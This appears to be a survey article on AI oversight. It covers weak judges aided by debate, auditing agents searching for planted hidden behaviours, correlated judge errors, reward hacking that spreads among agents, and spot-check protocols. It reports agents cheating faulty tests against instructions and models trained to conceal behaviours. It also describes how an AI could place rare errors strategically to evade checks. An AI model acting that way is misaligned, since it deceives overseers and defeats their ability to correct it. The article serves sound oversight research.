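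In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when a critic helps a judge weaker than the system it judges. A strong model solved a problem, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles with known answers. Their update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics.

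The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The judge saw the solution either alone, with the solver's extended defence, or with one critique.

| Task and judge | Solution alone | With defence | With critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
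| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success in five of eight cases, because they compare it with the solver's defence. Compared with the solution alone, the critique clearly helped in only four of the eight. For gpt-oss on maths, the critique looks useful only because the defence misled the judge. In the successful cases, further rounds after the first critique added almost nothing.

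In the original study's three successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with the defence, and rejected right ones about equally often with both. So the critics mostly exposed real flaws and raised few false alarms. For training, reducing wrong endorsements matters more than reducing wrong rejections, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the AI to produce more of them.

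Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge in the programming tasks. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

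Even the successful judges may be relying on the critic more than checking it. In the programming tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's output without checking it. If so, the distinguisher class in practice includes the critic's abilities but few of the judge's.

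Aids for human checkers have done less well. Recchia and colleagues gave each of 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also got GPT-4's suggestions for checking that particular answer. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research.

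Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some participants took the lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A current model would probably write better suggestions, but people would still tend to look for confirmation. An overseer should always check whether an aided reviewer does better than they would by accepting the AI's answer.

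### Auditing agents and planted flaws

An auditing agent is an AI that investigates another AI for hidden problems and chooses its own questions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such an agent finds a flaw that is really there. It uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or flattering the user. The models were also trained not to admit the behaviour. The agent, a small Claude model, investigated each one and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

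The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many document openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 82.6% to 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

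At these rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose half of all models have such a flaw, and someone can check all ten guesses perfectly. If all ten are wrong, there is still a 30% chance that the model is flawed when the best tool is used, and a 44% chance if the model is of the hardest kind.

AuditBench provides much less evidence about false alarms, because every model had a planted flaw and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

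### When checkers miss the same flaws

Adding a second checker is an obvious way to catch more flaws, but its value depends on whether it misses the same ones. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r.

If two checkers each miss 20% of problems and their misses are independent, 4% of problems get past both. That share doubles to 8% when the misses have a correlation of 0.25, and rises to 13% at 0.56. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, because the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

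In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 95%, they score 0.72, because they have 13 of the 18 possible percentage points of agreement above 82%.

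Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more accurate ones scored higher on similarity to models from other developers. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. These results come from older models and multiple-choice questions, and they don't establish why the mistakes are similar.

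Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors 5% of the time, each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and found little effect, but they tested weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels would matter little. The true correlation between the strongest judges is therefore probably below 0.56, though wrong labels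 are unlikely to explain all of the measured correlation.

Large panels of models also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Cleverer ways of combining their votes hardly helped.

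Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often a whole panel misses the same flaw. If three checkers each miss 20% of flaws and every pair is uncorrelated, the share that all three miss can still be anything from zero to 4%. Disagreement between checkers can't determine that share either, because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, it can't expose an error that all of them endorse.

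Written grading criteria, or rubrics, don't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of judge and found that the language models also made nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. The human graders may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, which would mislead any judge that follows the rubric, whatever its training.

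### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up the same fault while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which code could pass only by cheating, and instructed them not to cheat. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

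Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

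Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary work. But AI-written tests that expect the wrong output are common, and each one gives agents a similar opportunity to cheat. An overseer that measures error rates on agents working alone could badly underestimate the rates for the same agents in a team. The labelled cases should come from agents that share records as they will when deployed, and it would be sensible to keep rejected cheats out of those records.

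### Making checkers fail differently

One way to address shared blind spots is to use checkers from different model families, which also avoids some favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after controlling for answer quality. The evidence that mixing families reduces shared errors is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, it was 0.40 within one family and 0.42 across providers.

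Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent votes don't guarantee better verdicts. On the same questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

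A weak checker may be more useful for raising objections than for voting. If the overseer investigates everything that either of two checkers flags, it misses only the flaws that both miss, but it gets more false alarms. Suppose each checker misses 20% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 4% of flaws and flags 19% of sound changes. If both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.56, the pair misses 13% of flaws and flags 14% of sound changes.

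Checkers can also differ in method. In AuditBench, an agent that could read transcripts from an automated tool called Petri did slightly worse overall than one that could only hold ordinary conversations. But in 41 of 64 runs it found models that defer to mistaken users, compared with 17 for the conversation-only agent.

Another reply is to measure checkers on known flaws. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) scores AI-written tests by how many deliberately planted faults they detect, which is a more informative measure than how much of the code they run. The same approach can measure how correlated two checkers' misses are. Two checkers that each miss 20% of flaws should both miss about four of 100 planted flaws if their misses are independent, and about 13 if the correlation is 0.56. This takes few cases, and the overseer knows the right answers because it planted the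 flaws. To measure false alarms, it also needs cases it knows are sound.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in other ways, which weakens them as a test. For example, someone who tested the best tool in AuditBench only on models trained with documents would rate it too highly. An overseer should plant flaws in several ways and treat the lowest detection rate as the more realistic guide to natural flaws.

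A third safeguard is to use tests simple enough for a person to read. A reader can see what "touches login code and is faulty" measures, and can often spot a unit test that merely repeats the code's mistake. Restricting an AI to short, readable tests also reduces the number of labelled cases needed. If each test uses only three answers from a list of 50 questions, about 4,800 cases are enough to check the average error on every possible group at ε = 0.05. But a person can read 1,000 sensible tests without noticing that none covers two users acting at the same moment.

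## Rare failures that average-case tests miss

An overseer can close most of the gaps described so far by adding tests to the class, but one gap remains however large the class is. Suppose an AI's predictions equal the true probabilities except on a set of cases with total probability μ. Outside that set, real and generated outcomes follow the same probabilities, so any test says yes equally often on both. Therefore

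for every test A, |Pr(A(x, y) = 1) − Pr(A(x, ỹ) = 1)| ≤ μ.

This holds for single-case tests of any size and at every access level, including tests that read the AI's code. If the tolerance is μ or more, the AI passes every such test, and the guarantee covers none of its failures.

### One failure in 100,000

Suppose an AI judges every code change correctly except for one in 100,000, which hides a way around the login check. The AI gives these changes a 0% chance of being faulty, though all of them are. The best possible test picks out exactly these changes and has an advantage of 0.00001. At a tolerance of 0.01, the AI would pass even if such changes were 1,000 times as common.

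Ruling out such failures requires a tolerance below 0.00001. At the 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration, that takes about 10¹⁵ labelled cases. Labelling them at ten minutes a case would take more than 80 billion years of full-time work. Meta's automated route has handled about 331,000 changes, of which about three would be failures of this kind.

The figure of 10¹⁵ is for the worst case, and an overseer with one particular test in mind needs far fewer labels. In generated outcomes, a change that the AI gave a 0% chance of being faulty is never faulty, so a single real fault in such a change exposes the AI. A sample of 300,000 changes has a 95% chance of containing one. Labelling them would still take more than 25 years, and the method works only because the AI is so certain. If the AI instead gave every change a 10% chance of being faulty, and this was right for all but the dangerous ones, the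 extra faults would be hard to see among the ordinary ones. A test of the overall fault rate would need about a billion cases for the excess to reach even one standard error.

A test run on a batch of 100,000 changes can have an advantage of up to 0.63, the chance that the batch contains at least one dangerous change, but someone still has to label the whole batch.

### Errors placed on purpose

An error rate of one in 100,000 changes might be acceptable if the errors fell at random. Suppose one change in 10,000 touches the credentials that control a company's live systems. Random errors would affect such a change about once in a billion changes. An AI that chose where to make its errors could make them all in credential changes, getting a tenth of those changes wrong with the same overall error rate.

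UK AISI's alignment team raises this worry in its research agenda. Learning theory usually guarantees success on a fraction 1 − ε of cases and treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced AI strategically chooses where those failures occur. The team's outline of a safety argument for debate therefore requires the developer to argue separately that being right most of the time is enough.

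The agenda offers no evidence that current models concentrate their errors in the rare cases that matter. To do so, an AI would have to recognise those cases and behave differently on them, but this pattern is easy to train, as Santos-Grueiro showed with a small model that switched labels when a signal was present. Accidental errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since models tend to do worse on unusual cases.

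### Sampling and weighting by harm

An overseer can respond by testing more heavily where a failure would do the most damage. If all the dangerous changes are credential changes, they make up a tenth of the credential changes. Sampling only credential changes then raises the advantage from 0.00001 to 0.1, and 1/ε³ falls from 10¹⁵ to 1,000.

This works only if the overseer picks the right slice, and an AI that learns which slice the overseer picked can make its errors elsewhere. The cases may also be scarce. To find 1,000 credential changes, the overseer would need about 10 million changes in total.

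Another option is to weight each test by the harm a failure would cause. Weighting alone doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because a few rare cases with enormous weights make the average very noisy. Sampling cases in proportion to harm gives the same comparison without that noise. If a fault in a credential change does 10,000 times as much harm as any other fault, credential changes make up half of this sample, and the dangerous ones produce an advantage of 0.05. The tests still depend on the overseer's estimates of harm, which may be wrong for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

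Squaring the error at each predicted value before averaging can also help. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* covers this measure, for which the number of cases needed grows as 1/ε^1.5. At ε = 0.00001 that is about 32 million. An error of 100 percentage points (1.0) stays the same when squared, so this measure detects a rare failure if the AI gives the failing cases a score of their own. But if they share a score of 0% with most other changes, the average error at that score is tiny, and squaring makes it negligible.

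When the rare event is a harmful answer from a language model, the overseer can make it more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model by steering its internal activity, samples answers from them, and reweights each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An ordinary set of 500 samples would have about a 5% chance of containing any such answer. The method estimates the risk for a given question, so someone still has to think of the question. It could also badly underestimate the risk of a failure that the steering doesn't bring out.

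### When later cases differ from the tested ones

If natural cases are scarce, an overseer may have to write artificial ones, which can differ from those the AI meets in use. Let w(x) be how many times as likely case x is in use as in testing. If the true probabilities g(x) stay the same, the advantage of a test in use is

|E[w(x)·f(x)·(g(x) − p(x))]|,

where the average is over the tested cases and f is 1, −1 or 0, as in the regularity lemma. If w never exceeds K, and the class also contains the test with its results weighted by w/K, this is at most Kε. An overseer who expects credential changes to become up to five times as common can therefore prepare by including the weighted tests and using a tolerance five times as strict.

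Preparing for an attacker is much harder. Someone who discovers that the AI approves a particular hidden flaw can put that flaw in every submission, which raises the failure rate from one in 100,000 to 100%.

UK AISI suggests continuing to train the AI while it is in use, so that a good reward signal can correct any dishonesty that arises when the AI meets new kinds of cases. It acknowledges that this won't make the AI perfectly honest, which is a serious problem when a single dishonest answer could do great harm. It also mentions the simple idea of averaging over many outputs and never acting on just one. This could work for a risk score, but not for a code change, because each change either enters the codebase or doesn't.

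### Debate with a guarantee for every question

A rival approach aims for a correct answer to each question instead of good predictions on average. Li and colleagues published such a debate protocol in October 2026. It has two AIs, Alice and Bob, and works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Alice splits it into q subclaims and says which are true. An agreed rule must turn these answers into Alice's answer to the question.
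3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the subclaims. If this number, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they return to step 2 with that subclaim.
5. After d splits, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the verdict matches Alice's answer.

Suppose Alice justifies a statistical assumption by claiming that most of 99 published papers support it, and says that 66 do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a paper she is wrong about. The sensitivity ρ is the inverse of this chance, about 4. If Alice instead says that only 50 papers support the assumption, she might be wrong about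 just one of them, so ρ is 50, and she loses if the limit on ρ is 4.

For other rules, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, which is called the fractional block sensitivity. He then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, her errors about the subclaims form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. This works even if Bob doesn't know which subclaims are false, the difficulty that made obfuscated arguments so hard to attack. The limit on ρ is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

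Over d levels, a single run exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so Bob needs on the order of ρ^d runs. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 runs raise the chance of exposing the error to 95%. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 9.5 billion judgements (99⁵).

In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both AIs, unlike in prover-estimator debate. Each does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect the new protocol to be easier to train, which is plausible, though they report no experiments. A single run still gives a weak training signal, because a dishonest Alice could win up to 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the example.

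They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose each split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different. Then for any checker that asks the person m questions, some change to the person's answers reverses the correct result but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right 95% of the time therefore needs at least 0.9·ρ^d questions, or about 920 in the example. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree and gets help from an honest Bob.

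The guarantee applies only to questions that are actually debated. If a developer uses debates to train an AI and then relies on its answers without debating them, rare failures can go unnoticed again.

The judge also has to be very reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal work on debate treats the person's judgements as correct by definition. The paper instead states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. In the example, if the judge is wrong at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice loses about 31 of 3,100 runs, while Bob may expose a dishonest Alice only about three times. The overseer would have to send each lost run to more judges. If all the judges make the same mistake, Alice has to make it too to win.

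### One AI and spot checks

Debate also requires the second AI to perform its role. *How to Avoid Debate* criticises the usual assumptions that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It instead assumes that the task's result stays the same even if up to a fraction r of the underlying human answers change. A task can often gain this robustness through repetition, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

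The AI, or prover, lists every question used in the computation, with its answer. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers, and the overseer can check this proof by standard methods without consulting anyone. The overseer also compares a random sample of the answers with real human judgements. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction r of the answers must be false, so a sample of about 1.8/r answers has at most a 1/6 chance of containing no false ones. For r = 0.01, this takes about 180 human judgements, however long the list is.

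The prover must not be able to change the list once it knows which entries the overseer will check. One protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* has the prover commit to the list with a cryptographic hash, which protects only against cheaters with limited computing power. The paper's protocols without cryptography make the overseer do more work. Another protocol needs only one judgement, but the source of judgements has to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be expressed that way, but nobody knows how to express human judgement that way.

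*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which an overseer can do to an AI but not to a person. The overseer can save the AI's state just after it has committed to its list, ask for one entry, then restore the saved state and ask for another. The AI can't adapt an answer to the other questions because it has no memory of them. This fails if the AI can use any storage that the overseer doesn't also restore, such as a file on another machine. Guan and colleagues add that the method doesn't rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which are under increasing scrutiny because of AI.

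An experiment tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier that saw six pixels at a time replaced the human judge, and the task was to decide by majority vote whether an image showed a given digit. As the number of votes grew from 256 to 67 million, the overseer made a median of only 74 to 80 queries to the classifier. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, checking took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

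This shows that the protocol is practical to run, but not that it helps with oversight. The researchers chose images on which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that the overseer could have estimated the majority just as easily by sampling votes without a prover. The protocol would be useful for computations that do more with the answers than take a majority, or that use them to choose later questions.

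Spot checks can also require more judgements than debate. In the five-level example, errors in about 0.015% of the bottom answers can be enough to overturn the result, so finding one with 95% probability takes about 20,000 judgements, compared with 3,100 in debate. Debate needs fewer because Bob never checks a paper that Alice already says doesn't support the claim. The prover also needs all 9.5 billion answers, most of which it would have to predict in practice. An AI that predicts people's answers with 99% accuracy would pass 180 spot checks only 16% of the time, so the overseer would have to allow some mismatches, which requires a larger margin of robustness.

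### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Some such assumption is necessary. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study computations that consult a black box whose answers are random. They prove that no general method can verify a computation of t steps with substantially fewer than t questions to the box, even if the overseer can question the prover over many rounds and cheaters have limited computing power. This is because the result can depend on a single answer, which an overseer who asks only a few questions will probably miss. Human judgement isn't random, so the theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts that use its structure, but nobody has found a general one.

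*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes two ways around this limit, an honest opponent and a robust computation, and adds a third, in which the judge attaches a cryptographic signature to every answer. The prover can then show that it used genuine answers, so the overseer doesn't have to ask the judge again. Signatures also let the overseer verify a result without seeing the confidential data behind it. But the judge still has to answer every question in the computation, so signatures save only the overseer's time.

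The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Task | Judge | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based guarantee | Tested cases resemble later ones | Labels a sample, unless later events supply the outcomes | May be dishonest |
| Debate with limited sensitivity | Every split has ρ below the limit | Gives about ρ^d reliable verdicts per question | Alice can answer all the subclaims; Bob follows the protocol |
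| Proof with spot checks | Someone can write it as a computation that tolerates a fraction r of wrong answers | Gives about 2/r reliable verdicts per question | Prover may lie, but can't break the cryptography or escape rewinding |
| Proof with signed answers | Someone can write it as a computation | Answers and signs every question | Prover may lie, but can't forge signatures |

The assumption about Bob is fairly easy to satisfy. His part is a calculation and a random draw, so for a simple rule such as a majority vote, the overseer could do it without a second AI. The assumptions about the task are much harder to satisfy. Spot checks require someone to be able to describe the whole computation in advance, and *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to describe. Debate lets Alice split the question as she goes, but it still requires an agreed rule for combining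 the subclaims.

Many of the tasks people want AI to do have no such rule. Nobody can write a computation that takes a large code change and some human judgements and reliably determines whether the change will cause a fault within 60 days. But the company can wait 60 days and observe the outcome, which is all a class-based guarantee requires. It is also the only one of these guarantees that applies to a prediction such as "10% likely to be faulty", which no single outcome can prove right or wrong.

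A class-based guarantee also has some value when a question is too hard for the AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in complexity theory, so research on oversight should focus on learning. An honest Alice can't win a debate if she can't answer the subclaims, but an AI that can't tell which changes are faulty can still give probabilities that are right on average.

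If a task has no usable breakdown and a single failure would be disastrous, none of these guarantees is enough. The overseer can test the riskiest slices more heavily, but it also has to limit the damage one wrong approval can do, for example by releasing each change to a few users first.
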